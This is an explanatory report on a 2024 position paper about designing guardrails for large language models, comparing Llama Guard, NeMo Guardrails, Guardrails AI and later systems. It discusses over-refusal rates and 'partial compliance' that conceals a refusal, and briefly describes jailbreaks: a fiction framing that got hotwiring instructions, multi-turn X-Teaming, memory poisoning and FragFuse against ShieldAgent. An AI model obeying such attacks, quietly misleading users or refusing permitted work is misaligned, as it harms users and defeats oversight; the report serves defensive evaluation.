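# The ICML 2024 position paper on systematic design of guardrails for large language models

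## What a guardrail is, and the paper's case against three existing tools

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes text in reply to requests. The abilities that let it draft a letter also let it write hate speech, repeat personal data from its training text or invent a medical reference. Developers try to prevent this by training the model further, often using human ratings of its answers, and by installing guardrails, which are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs and can block or change them.

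Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Building Guardrails for Large Language Models Requires Systematic Design* that engineers should build guardrails the way they build the software in cars and aircraft. Six of the paper's nine authors were at the University of Liverpool. The group posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv on 2 February 2024 as *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* and revised it on 29 May. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the paper that July. "Position" in the title marks the conference's track for papers that argue for a view.

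### The argument

A company that rents access to a closed model cannot retrain it, and retraining is expensive even for those who can, so a filter on the inputs and outputs is often the only safeguard available. Such a guardrail must enforce the requirements of its application, which Dong and colleagues sort into freedom from unintended responses such as hate speech, compliance with ethical principles (fairness, privacy, copyright), and control of hallucination, in which a model states invented facts. Requirements differ between countries and between a company's internal tool and a public one, and they can conflict. Dong and colleagues argue that existing open-source tools supply only basic infrastructure, consisting of a language for writing rules and an example workflow, with no thorough study of whether anyone can make a satisfactory guardrail out of them. They conclude that developers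 need a systematic process that runs from specification through design, implementation and testing to release, as the standards ISO 26262 (for road vehicles) and DO-178 (for aircraft software) require.

The premises are plausible, but the last step is weak. If current tools are only infrastructure, somebody has to do more work, but it doesn't follow that this particular process would produce better guardrails. A careful team might build a good guardrail on an existing toolkit without any formal standard, and a team that followed every stage might still ship a poor filter if nobody could say what counted as toxic. Dong and colleagues concede that fairness and toxicity are hard to define precisely. They support the process by analogy with other industries and give no example of a team that built a better guardrail by following it.

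### What counts as a guardrail

Dong and colleagues define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, such as a model's input, its output or both, and determines whether and how to act to reduce the risks in them. In their example, a guardrail may block a request connected with child exploitation before the model processes it, or alter the answer until it is harmless. They exclude accuracy because they consider it the model's job, but they include hallucination. This distinction is weak, since a filter that catches an invented reference is checking accuracy.

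Llama Guard, one of the three tools the paper reviews, is a classifier from Meta. It outputs a label, and other code has to read the label and then block the message, warn the user or let it through. On a strict reading of the definition, Llama Guard is only a component, and the guardrail is Llama Guard plus that code. The distinction matters in practice because two companies can run the same classifier with different thresholds and end up with very different filters.

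Much of the paper's advice on fairness and privacy also falls outside its definition of a guardrail. For fairness, Dong and colleagues recommend that guardrail developers clean the training data, fine-tune the model's parameters, run bias detectors over its outputs and keep updating the model with new data. Only the bias detectors fit the definition. For privacy, they want model developers to leave watermarked documents out of training and to make models "unlearn" a user's texts on request. This may be good advice, but a hospital or bank that buys access to somebody else's model can follow almost none of it, and they say guardrails matter most for such customers.

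The same blurring affects the evidence. To show that guardrails fail, the appendix prints conversations with ChatGPT, including one in which a request framed as fiction produced instructions for hotwiring a car. A reader can't tell from such a conversation whether a separate filter missed the request or the model's own safety training failed. The appendix also says ChatGPT now resists four published attacks, but in one of the four examples ChatGPT gives the hotwiring instructions again.

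Other researchers use the word more broadly. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, distinguish "embedded" rails, which training puts into the model, from "programmable" rails, which a developer adds at run time. Dong and colleagues' narrower definition covers only programmable rails. It is the better definition, and this report uses it from here on, because a developer can replace a separate program, switch it off, or test it on its own.

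### How the three tools worked

Dong and colleagues chose Llama Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI because all three were open source and the authors could get them running. They excluded products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google because these were closed or had too little documentation to reproduce. The descriptions below cover the tools as they stood in 2023 and early 2024, so they are a poor guide to the versions available in 2026.

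**Llama Guard.** Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took Llama 2, a general language model with seven billion parameters, and trained it further to sort text into safe and unsafe. Each request to the classifier has four parts:

- a numbered list of forbidden categories, each with a description in plain English
- an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply
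- the conversation itself
- the format for the answer

The classifier then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the categories that the text violates. The probability it assigns to that first word serves as a score, so an operator can make the filter stricter or looser by changing the threshold.

Meta's list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. An in-house team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses against it, and three quarters of them were used for training. For some training examples, the researchers removed the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the classifier to apply whatever list it received instead of a fixed definition of harm, so a user can write new categories without retraining it.

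Inan and colleagues evaluated Llama Guard by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when a classifier ranks every unsafe text above every safe one. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from Meta's own test set. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, with OpenAI's categories pasted into the request, it scored 0.847, against 0.856 for OpenAI's own moderation service. Adding two to four examples per category raised its score to 0.872. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, it scored only 0.626, but the OpenAI service scored 0.588. The researchers warned that their fine-tuning data was all in English, and that a cleverly written message might manipulate the classifier as it can any language model.

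**NeMo Guardrails.** NVIDIA's toolkit sits between the user and the language model and controls the course of a conversation. A developer writes scripts in a small language called Colang. The scripts contain sample user messages, a short label for the meaning of each (a "canonical form"), and flows that set out what should happen after a given label. When a message arrives, the system works in three stages:

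1. It converts the message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks up the most similar sample messages. It puts these into a prompt, and the language model writes a label for the new message.
2. If the label matches a flow, the toolkit takes the next step from that flow. If nothing matches, the language model proposes a step by analogy with the flows that exist.
3. The language model writes a reply that carries out the step.

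In a chatbot about the US jobs report, for instance, a developer might label the example question "What is this month's unemployment rate?" as "ask about headline numbers". To keep the bot out of politics, the developer writes a flow in which any political question leads to the step "inform cannot answer". The three chained calls cost about three times as much and take about three times as long as a single unguarded call.

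Developers can also attach checks written in Python, several of which Rebedea and colleagues supplied. The input check uses a language model to judge whether a message would make a model break its policies. The output check assesses whether a reply is legal, ethical and harmless. A fact-checking rail compares a reply with a source text, and a hallucination rail samples several answers to one question and tests whether they agree.

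**Guardrails AI**, the third tool, focuses on the form and quality of outputs. As Dong and colleagues describe it, the developer first writes a specification in an XML format called RAIL that sets the structure and data types of an acceptable answer. The developer then turns the specification into a "guard", adding classifiers for properties such as toxicity where needed, and wraps it around calls to the language model. Suppose the specification requires an age as a whole number and the model returns "about forty". The guard detects the error, generates a corrective prompt, gets a new answer and checks that one too. It is debatable whether a wrongly formatted age is a "risk" under the definition, but it probably is for an application that feeds the answer into a medical database.

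### The objections

Some of Dong and colleagues' objections apply to only one tool. Llama Guard is not guaranteed to be reliable, because its labels depend on how well a language model has understood the categories. NeMo's effectiveness depends closely on the nearest-neighbour search that finds similar messages. Guardrails AI handles only text. They also object that nobody has shown how any of the three tools handles unforeseen situations, whether their rule languages are expressive enough, or what happens when rules conflict.

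The remark about NeMo's search is only partly right. NVIDIA's researchers tested the toolkit on 231 banking queries covering 77 intents and let the search use all the sample messages. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced exactly the right label 77% of the time, and its gpt-3.5-turbo only 38%. The search was the same in both cases, so the language model matters a great deal. gpt-3.5-turbo tended to word its labels differently, and its score rose to 73% when the researchers accepted labels of similar meaning. The number of examples matters too. With one sample message per intent, text-davinci-003's score fell to 50%.

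NVIDIA more or less agrees with the charge that the tools are mere infrastructure. Rebedea and colleagues present their sample applications as demonstrations, advise developers to strengthen them, and call for thorough testing before any release. The charge fits Llama Guard less well, because a trained classifier with a published list of harms and measured accuracy on three datasets is much more than a rule language and an example workflow.

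### The comparison table

In an appendix Dong and colleagues compare the tools on five points. With their headings put into plainer words, the entries are these:

| | Llama Guard | NeMo Guardrails | Guardrails AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User can choose what to monitor | yes | yes | yes |
| User can force a preset response | no | yes | yes |
| Handles more than text | yes | yes | no |
| Checks the output | yes | no | yes |
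| Works with different language models | not applicable | no | yes |

The comparison is entirely qualitative. The authors ran all three tools but report no error rates, such as the share of harmful messages caught or the share of harmless ones blocked. They also leave out the rates that NVIDIA and Meta had already published.

Three of the fifteen entries conflict with the tools' own papers. The first lists NeMo as having no output check. Dong and colleagues write that NeMo does not validate text further once a GPT model has generated it, but Rebedea and colleagues describe an output moderation rail that a reply must pass before it reaches the user. The developer has to switch this rail on, but that doesn't justify the entry, because Guardrails AI gets a "yes" for checks that the developer has to specify too. The body of Dong and colleagues' paper also contradicts the appendix by describing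 NeMo functions that detect harmful and toxic outputs.

The appendix also states that NeMo is available only with ChatGPT, but the position paper's main text describes the toolkit as not limited to GPT. NVIDIA's paper reports tests with the open models Falcon, Dolly and Llama 2 as well as OpenAI's models.

The remaining conflict is over Llama Guard, which gets a "yes" for handling more than text, but the original version was a fine-tuned text model whose training examples, tests and input format were all text. NeMo's "yes" in the same row has little support. Colang can represent events such as a click or a gesture, so a flow could in principle respond to one, but the safety checks that NVIDIA tested read text.

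Peer review did not correct these mistakes, which also appear in the accepted manuscript's table. They do not undermine the paper's argument, which depends only on the claim that the tools leave most of the work to the developer. But the table is not a reliable guide for choosing a tool, and the mistakes are embarrassing in a paper that calls for rigorous verification.

### What NeMo's own tests found

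The comparison could have included results like those from NVIDIA's moderation test. Rebedea and colleagues used 100 ordinary helpful prompts and 100 harmful ones, drawn from those that human raters had scored as most successful at getting bad answers out of a model. They counted a prompt as blocked if the user got no real answer, whether because the model refused or because a rail was triggered.

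| | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no rails | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, input and output rails | about 99% | 2% |
| text-davinci-003, no rails | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input rail only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003, input and output rails | 97% | 5% |

The rails made a very large difference for the older text-davinci-003, which refused few prompts on its own. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the gain was about six prompts out of a hundred, small enough that a different sample might have changed it noticeably.

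False refusals, or harmless requests that get blocked, would matter more in use than they appear to in the table. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. At NVIDIA's rates, adding the rails to gpt-3.5-turbo would stop about six more of the harmful messages but also block 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the six are, so the answer would differ for a bank and a chemistry tutor.

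The test was also easy. Nobody wrote the harmful prompts to evade NeMo's checks, as a determined attacker would, and the helpful prompts were real everyday queries, not selected to include harmless ones that sound dangerous. NVIDIA's figures therefore show that the rails work against known kinds of misuse, but they provide little evidence about jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a safeguard.

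### Reception

Acceptance at ICML is weaker evidence for the paper's thesis than it may seem. ICML (2024) asked reviewers of position papers to judge how well a paper supported its position, how much the topic mattered and whether it would start a useful discussion, and told them not to comment on whether they agreed. Unlike the form for ordinary papers, the form for position papers had no separate score for technical soundness, which may help to explain how the table passed review. ICML also promised in these instructions to make reviews of accepted papers public, but ICML (2025) described public reviews as new, so the 2024 reviews may never have been published.

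Seven of the nine authors and five new colleagues soon extended the work in *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024). The survey repeats the definition and the descriptions of the three tools almost word for word, and adds TruLens, Guidance AI and LMQL. The additions again fit the definition only loosely. According to the survey, developers use TruLens to evaluate and improve applications, and it does not constrain a model's inputs or outputs. Guidance AI and LMQL restrict what a model can write while it is writing, rather than inspecting the finished text.

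The survey also replaces the comparison table. The new table drops the rows on output checks, images and supported models, and instead lists eight properties, including toxicity, privacy and robustness. No tool gets a tick for robustness. Llama Guard gets one for hallucination, although none of Meta's six categories covers false statements. Like the earlier table, the new one gives no error rates for its ticks.

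In *SoK*, a review of privacy technologies for AI, Oualha (2025) lists guardrails among the ways to keep a model from revealing memorised personal data. Oualha repeats the paper's judgement that Llama Guard, NeMo and Guardrails AI combine learned and rule-based parts in the simplest, loosely coupled way, and recommends closer integration, but reports no new tests of the tools. Oualha also calls guardrails "programmable, rule-based systems", a phrase from the follow-up survey, and so probably took the judgement from that survey too. The phrase is wrong for Llama Guard, which is a neural network trained on labelled examples.

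## Deciding what a guardrail should block

Someone has to write the categories that Llama Guard checks or the flows that NeMo follows, and Dong and colleagues think this is often what makes building a guardrail difficult. They divide the requirements into four groups, each with its own difficulties: unintended responses, fairness, privacy and copyright, and hallucination.

A filter can recognise a slur in a single message, but fairness is harder to check because it is a property of many answers taken together. A recruitment chatbot, for example, could favour men for engineering jobs without writing a sentence that a filter would flag. Dong and colleagues therefore expect any definition of fairness to compare distributions of answers. For hallucination, they point to semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. It is low if ten sampled answers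 give the same date in different words, and high if they give ten different dates. This measure detects guesses, but not an error that the model repeats every time.

Fairness can also conflict with privacy. A developer who wants to check whether a chatbot treats ethnic groups equally needs to know users' ethnicity, but a privacy rule may forbid collecting it.

### Where to set the threshold

Dong and colleagues object that the popular practice of blocking text above a set level of predicted toxicity has no valid justification, and later results support them. In *OpenGuardrails*, a paper about their own product, Wang and Li (2025) report F1 scores for Qwen3Guard, a classifier that counts controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 100 is perfect. Switching the largest version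 from strict to loose raised its F1 on the ToxicChat dataset from 68.9 to 82.8, but lowered it on another dataset, Aegis, from 91.4 to 76.0. Since the classifier was the same, the people who labelled the two datasets probably used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

Wang and Li's OpenGuardrails, like Llama Guard, lets the customer choose the categories and the threshold. OpenGuardrails accepts new choices with each request. The paper's example thresholds are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the lowest blocks the most. A bank could check for leaked data and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site could switch off the political category.

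This is flexible, but it doesn't justify any particular threshold. Justifying one requires comparing how bad the two possible errors are. Let H be the loss from letting a harmful message through and F the loss from a false refusal, and suppose the score p is accurate, so that 30% of messages with a score of 0.3 really are harmful. The expected loss is then p × H if the message is let through and (1 − p) × F if it is blocked, so blocking is better when p is above F / (F + H). A threshold of 0.3 makes sense if a missed harm is about 2.3 times as bad as a false refusal. A threshold of 0.7 requires the reverse, which would be hard to defend for bomb-making instructions.

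### The same words in different settings

What a guardrail should block depends on the application. Dong and colleagues give the example of crime prevention, where words such as "guns" and "crime" are routine and a guardrail must allow them. A general filter that treats these words as warning signs would be useless to a police analyst.

General filters can also miss harmful requests phrased in technical terms. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead people about risk, but the wording doesn't sound dangerous. The researchers, from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and had GPT-4o write harmful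 and harmless prompts using them. They then trained a classifier on these prompts and more general data. On their own test set, its F1 score for prompts was 93.3, compared with 84.4 for WildGuard, a strong general classifier, 59.3 for the original Llama Guard and 0.5 for OpenAI's moderation service.

The advantage is probably smaller in practice, since the test prompts came from the same process as the specialist training prompts. When Choi and colleagues removed the specialist data from training, F1 on prompts fell to 85.3, about WildGuard's level. But F1 on the models' responses fell only from 92.7 to 92.0, still well above WildGuard's 77.4, so the specialist data explains hardly any of the lead there.

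Some of the labels are also debatable. The dataset labels a question about arbitrage betting (backing every outcome with different bookmakers to lock in a profit) as harmful. According to the accompanying explanation, the practice isn't always illegal, and the main objection is that many platforms forbid it. A bookmaker might want to block that question, but it is less clear why a bank should.

Users differ even within one setting. Hu, Dong and Huang, who also co-wrote the position paper, address this problem in a later paper, *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024). They start with the example of a fixed guardrail that keeps refusing a police officer's legitimate questions about crime. Their system gives each user a trust score between 0 and 1, based partly on credentials that third parties have confirmed and partly on the user's record of safe and unsafe messages.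 If a request breaks the rules, the guardrail allows an answer only when the score reaches a threshold, and higher scores unlock more sensitive material.

In a test with 520 harmful prompts and invented user profiles, the system allowed 97.53% of trusted users' prompts within their own field and 0.83% of those outside it. Llama Guard barely distinguished between the two, allowing 96.30% and 89.94%.

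But the test counts access as a success, and the prompts came from public collections that include many plainly harmful requests, so a computer scientist who got help writing a virus would improve the result. Credentials show who somebody is, which is weak evidence of what they intend to do. If a top-ranked authority vouches for a user, the formula puts all the weight on credentials and none directly on the user's own record, though the system verifies users again after every ten high-risk interactions. Hu and colleagues also suggest requiring a human expert's approval for topics with catastrophic potential, which seems a much better safeguard than a high score.

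### Who decides

Dong and colleagues propose that a multidisciplinary group of experts work out, justify and validate the requirements for each context. They draw on sociotechnical theory and the whole-system approach from health care. Sociotechnical theory, which goes back to Trist and Bamforth's work on coal mining in the 1950s, treats people and technology as interdependent parts of one system. For a hospital chatbot, this would mean asking what nurses do when the guardrail blocks a legitimate question. If they paste the question into an unfiltered chatbot on their phones, a stricter guardrail makes patients' data less safe. In the whole-system approach, local stakeholders develop a joint solution and keep adjusting it, instead of each department fixing its own part.

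Dong and colleagues say this approach has worked in health care, but the works they cite cover managing diabetes in primary care and improving the wellbeing of health workers, neither of which is close to writing software requirements.

Both ideas are sensible, but they amount to little more than advice to consult people. Dong and colleagues don't say who should be on the team, who decides if the lawyer wants to block a topic and the doctor wants to allow it, or what evidence would show that a requirement is right. They want community standards to come from a consensus among developers, users and the people affected. These groups may not agree on the hard questions, and for those the paper mainly points to software engineering methods for resolving conflicts between requirements.

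A school project shows how much of this work a developer can put off. Niknazar, Haley and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production*, listed five requirements for a guardrail in American schools:

1. It prevents harmful content, in line with the school district's safety requirements.
2. It avoids topics unsuitable for young children.
3. It can explain its decisions where applicable.
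4. It keeps to the curriculum.
5. It has a baseline set of rules that can be adapted to local, state and federal requirements.

The developers tackled the first three and left the other two for future work. The fifth would give school boards and local authorities the most say. The developers drew up the topic lists for the training data themselves, and put divorce and separation among the "controversial or irrelevant" topics that the guardrail should reject. A teacher or a child psychologist might have pointed out that some pupils' parents are separating.

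Choi and colleagues used experts only to check labels. Several of the paper's authors, who work in banking, reviewed the financial part of the test set and agreed closely with the labels that three language models had assigned. No doctor or lawyer checked the medical and legal parts. Neither project compared requirements written by a mixed team with requirements written by developers alone, so neither tested the central claim of the multidisciplinary proposal.

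### Safety against usefulness

The conflict Dong and colleagues discuss most is between safety and what they call intelligence, which here mostly means usefulness. They cite Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that ChatGPT's answers to sensitive questions shrank from over 600 characters in March 2023 to about 140 in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that fine-tuning had probably changed how the model behaved without reducing what it could do.

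The shorter answers that Dong and colleagues link to the adoption of a guardrail are probably not evidence about guardrails in the position paper's sense of the word. OpenAI had updated the model between the two dates, and a change in the model can shorten answers without any external filter. To find the effect of a guardrail, researchers have to keep the model fixed and switch the filter on and off, as NVIDIA did in its moderation test. Length is also a poor measure of usefulness, since a short refusal may be no worse than a long one that lectures the user.

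In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to play users with either harmless or malicious motives and to rate eight chatbot responses each, 3,840 in all. The responses included flat refusals, refusals with reasons, redirections to a safer topic, partial compliance (general information without usable details) and full answers. Participants liked full answers best, even when playing malicious users. Among the alternatives, they preferred partial compliance, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Their assigned motive made very little difference overall.

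If this holds outside the experiment, a developer can reduce the harm of a false refusal by rewriting the refusal message, without changing the classifier. But partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is deliberately vague and doesn't disclose the refusal. That conflicts with transparency, one of the principles Dong and colleagues want developers to follow. It could also do harm, because someone with a real question about a drug overdose may take a vague answer for a complete one, whereas a clear refusal would at least prompt them to look elsewhere. The participants were playing roles and had no such need, so their ratings can't show whether partial compliance would cause this harm.

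### Choosing between imperfect options

Where requirements conflict, Dong and colleagues recommend finding the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one goal without losing on another. They would combine this with statistical certification of each single requirement. Suppose a team has three settings for a guardrail (the figures are invented):

| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests refused |
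|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 95% | 12% |
| Setting B | 90% | 4% |
| Setting C | 88% | 6% |

B stops more harmful requests than C and refuses fewer harmless ones, so the team can discard C without discussing values. A and B are both on the Pareto front. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, moving from B to A stops five more of them and refuses another 792 harmless ones, or about 158 false refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. If 1,000 of the 10,000 are harmful, the ratio falls to about 14. The team can calculate this ratio, but somebody still has to decide whether stopping more harmful requests justifies the extra false refusals.

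In practice, catching more inappropriate messages often means wrongly flagging more appropriate ones. Niknazar and colleagues report six versions of their school guardrail, ranging from one that caught 65.83% of inappropriate messages and wrongly flagged 3.49% of appropriate ones to one that caught 80.83% and wrongly flagged 7.56%. Every version that caught more also raised more false alarms, so all six are on the Pareto front, and none can be eliminated for being worse than another on both measures.

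The largest comparison here is by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They tested 13 guardrail settings against nine kinds of jailbreak, with Llama 3 8B as the main model to protect, and scored each setting on five measures:

- the share of attacks that got a harmful answer
- the share of attacks that the guardrail itself missed
- extra delay
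- extra memory
- false refusals

For the ranking they took the last three from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They rescaled each measure so that the best setting got 1 and the worst 0, and ranked the settings by the plain average. Some of the results were these:

| | Attacks that succeeded | False-refusal score (1 is best) | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 23.7% | – | – |
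| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 0.89 | 1 |
| Llama Guard, checking outputs | 22.5% | 0.95 | 2 |
| GuardReasoner, checking outputs | 14.1% | 0.91 | 11 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 0.49 | 12 |
| GuardReasoner, checking inputs | 13.5% | 0.56 | 13 |

SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in copies of a prompt and compares the answers, did worse than no guardrail. X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail. GradientCuff cut that rate to 64%, but it stayed at 85% or higher with every other setting. A version of SelfDefend refused harmless prompts most often, rejecting 22.1% of those in OR-Bench.

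Wang, Ji and colleagues conclude that no guardrail is best on every measure and that the right choice depends on context. Their ranking involves a value judgement, because it uses a plain average that gives memory use the same weight as successful attacks. GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons step by step before giving a verdict, stopped the most attacks when it checked inputs but came last overall, largely because it is slow and needs a lot of memory. A hospital with plenty of computing power might care only about successful attacks and false refusals. Averaging just those two scores moves GuardReasoner's output check from eleventh place to first. It beats Prompt Guard, the overall winner, on both scores, so Prompt Guard is not on the Pareto front for those two goals.

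## Combining learned classifiers with explicit rules

After a team decides what its guardrail should block, it must choose how the guardrail will identify it. A learned classifier can handle wording that nobody anticipated, but its mistakes are hard to predict. An explicit rule gives the same result every time but covers only the cases its author thought of. Dong and colleagues want guardrails to be neural-symbolic systems, which combine learned neural networks with explicit rules or logic. They think existing tools join the two parts too loosely.

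### Six ways to combine them

The computer scientist Henry Kautz introduced a classification of neural-symbolic systems in a February 2020 lecture. *Graph Neural Networks Meet Neural-Symbolic Computing* (Lamb, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes its six types. Dong and colleagues use this description and chose the example for Type 6 themselves.

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
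|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary neural network takes in symbols, such as words, and puts out symbols | Machine translation |
| 2 | A symbolic program draws on a neural network | AlphaGo, which combines a search through possible moves with a network |
| 3 | A network does one task and exchanges results with a symbolic system that does another | A network detects the objects in a picture, and a symbolic program answers questions about them |
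| 4 | Developers put symbolic knowledge into the network's training data | A network trained to solve integrals |
| 5 | A logical rule becomes part of the training objective, which penalises the network for breaking it | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | The network itself carries out symbolic reasoning | Pointer Networks, which learn to pick items from their input in a useful order |

### Where the three tools fit

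Dong and colleagues put Llama Guard and NeMo in Type 1 and Guardrails AI in Type 2. Llama Guard fits Type 1 because it is a network that takes text as input and outputs a label. Guardrails AI fits Type 2 because a symbolic program checks the answer and calls classifiers where necessary.

The paper seems to misclassify NeMo as Type 1. Dong and colleagues write that language models generate a safe answer "if requested by the Colang program", and a rule interpreter that calls a network is Type 2. The argument for Type 1 is that NeMo's language model labels each message and improvises when no flow matches, so the network controls much of the conversation.

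Whether a guardrail counts as Type 2 makes little difference. If a developer adds two lines of code that block every message Llama Guard labels unsafe, the combination is arguably Type 2, but Llama Guard alone still determines which messages are blocked.

### The argument for closer coupling

Dong and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. Current tools apply each rule independently, and it is unclear how they could handle rules that clash.
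2. Clashes are common in guardrails, so developers need a principled way to resolve them.
3. Learned components should handle frequent cases, for which there is plenty of data, and symbolic components should handle rare ones, in a way that people can interpret.
4. Because resolving clashes is complex, guardrails might need more closely coupled designs, such as Type 6.

Rules can clash only if at least one of them requires the system to do something, such as answer a patient's question or raise an alarm. If every rule only forbids things, as Llama Guard's categories do, a guardrail can satisfy them all by blocking everything.

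When rules clash, current tools handle it badly. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, finds that most frameworks choose which policy to apply by how similar its text is to the user's request. That similarity doesn't indicate which of two conflicting rules matters more.

### Resolving a clash

Dong and colleagues recommend a method that Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues published in 1998 for software requirements. It is based on the premise that requirements often become incompatible only in particular circumstances, called boundary conditions. Engineers write the requirements in logic and work out when they cannot all be met. They can then weaken one requirement, redesign the system so that those circumstances never arise, or specify how the system should recover.

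Consider a counselling chatbot with two rules:

- **Privacy:** never pass on what a user says.
- **Duty to warn:** if a user's life is in immediate danger, alert the user's emergency contact.

The duty-to-warn rule and the privacy filter conflict only when somebody is in danger. Suppose a user writes that they have taken an overdose. If the rules run independently, the duty-to-warn rule produces an alert, but the privacy filter blocks it because it contains health information, so nobody learns of the overdose. If the programmer had applied the privacy filter only to the chatbot's replies, the alert would have gone out, perhaps with the whole conversation attached. The result depends on where the programmer happened to put the filter.

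An explicit priority changes the privacy rule to "never pass on what a user says, except to tell the emergency contact that the user needs help when their life is in danger". The chatbot then sends a short alert and keeps the conversation private. Hospitals already use rules like this to control access to records, such as Baracaldo's example of a "break-the-glass" rule that lets an emergency doctor open the chart of another doctor's patient.

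The exception takes a line or two of ordinary code, so a conflict between rules does not by itself justify coupling the classifier and the rules more closely. Judging whether the user is in danger is harder, and calls for a learned classifier. Suppose 20 of 10,000 users are in danger, and the classifier recognises 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The chatbot would send 18 justified alerts and about 100 unjustified ones, and stating more clearly which rule takes priority would not reduce the number of unjustified alerts.

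### Rules with learned weights

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, combined rules and learning more closely than any of the three tools does. ShieldAgent protects AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as browsing a website or editing a file. Its developers prepare it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o extracts individual policies from documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook.
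2. GPT-4o translates each policy into temporal logic, a notation that can express order in time, as in "never delete data before the user has confirmed".
3. GPT-4o corrects bad translations, splits compound rules and merges duplicates. Human experts may then review the rules.
4. The system groups the rules by the action they govern and learns a weight for each from labelled examples.

When the agent is about to act, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that action and uses learned models and other tools to decide whether each rule's conditions are true. It then runs code to check each rule formally and combines the results into a verdict using the rules' weights. R²-Guard (2024), an earlier guardrail for language models by Kang and Li, also used weighted rules of this kind.

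The weights give ShieldAgent a way to handle clashes. It compares taking the action with not taking it. Each option's score is the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. ShieldAgent allows the action if

P(act) − P(don't act) ≥ ε,

where ε is a margin that the operator chooses. Suppose the duty to warn has weight 2 and privacy has weight 1. Sending the alert scores 2 and staying silent scores 1, so the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The difference is 0.46, and with ε at zero the alert goes out.

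This amounts to a soft priority, which has drawbacks. Three minor rules with weights of 0.7 would together outweigh the duty to warn. The weights also come from examples, which are scarce for the rare emergencies in which Dong and colleagues want symbolic components to take over. Chen and colleagues used weights because some of the extracted rules may be inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute would cause many false alarms.

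They tested ShieldAgent on recorded actions of a web agent. These are the results when an attacker had planted misleading examples in the agent's memory:

| | Accuracy | False alarms | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the whole policy | 73.3% | 7.6% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o, checking each rule separately | 82.0% | 18.1% | 75.3 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guardrail | 81.4% | 14.3% | 62.3 |
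| ShieldAgent | 90.4% | 5.6% | 31.1 |

The second row comes closest to a test of independent rules, because its method raised an alarm as soon as any one rule seemed broken. The method's many false alarms support Dong and colleagues' worry. But ShieldAgent also had a memory of past checks and two specially trained models, so the way it combines rules may explain only part of its lead.

The results were weaker when ShieldAgent supervised an agent live. On the software platform GitLab, it raised the share of successful tasks that complied with policy from 22.8% to 50.7%, so nearly half still broke a rule. Baracaldo describes an attack, FragFuse, that defeated ShieldAgent by splitting a forbidden instruction into pieces and hiding them among harmless content in long-term memory.

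ShieldAgent is closest to Type 3 because learned models supply the facts and a separate logical system reasons about them. However, the learned weights connect the two more tightly than Type 3 requires.

### Rules as ordinary code

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tried a much looser combination. They put ordinary program code between an agent and its tools. Before an airline agent cancels a ticket, for example, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the customer. They took written policies for three agents, judged which requirements such code could enforce, and then ran the agents with and without it. With GPT-5 as the model, the results were these:

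| Agent | Requirements that code could enforce | Tasks with a violation, without the code | Tasks completed, without the code | Tasks completed, with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. For 88 of the 93, a simple check was enough, such as comparing two values or asking the user to confirm.

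The code cut violations to zero, but this result was guaranteed because the researchers counted only violations of rules that the code enforced. For the medical agent, they implemented 23 of the 57 requirements, partly because ten of the others needed a clinician's knowledge, such as the right dosage units for a drug.

All three agents completed more tasks with the code, although the airline agent's gain was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps a blocked agent by explaining which rule it broke, so it can try something else. These results are good evidence that strict rules need not make an agent less useful.

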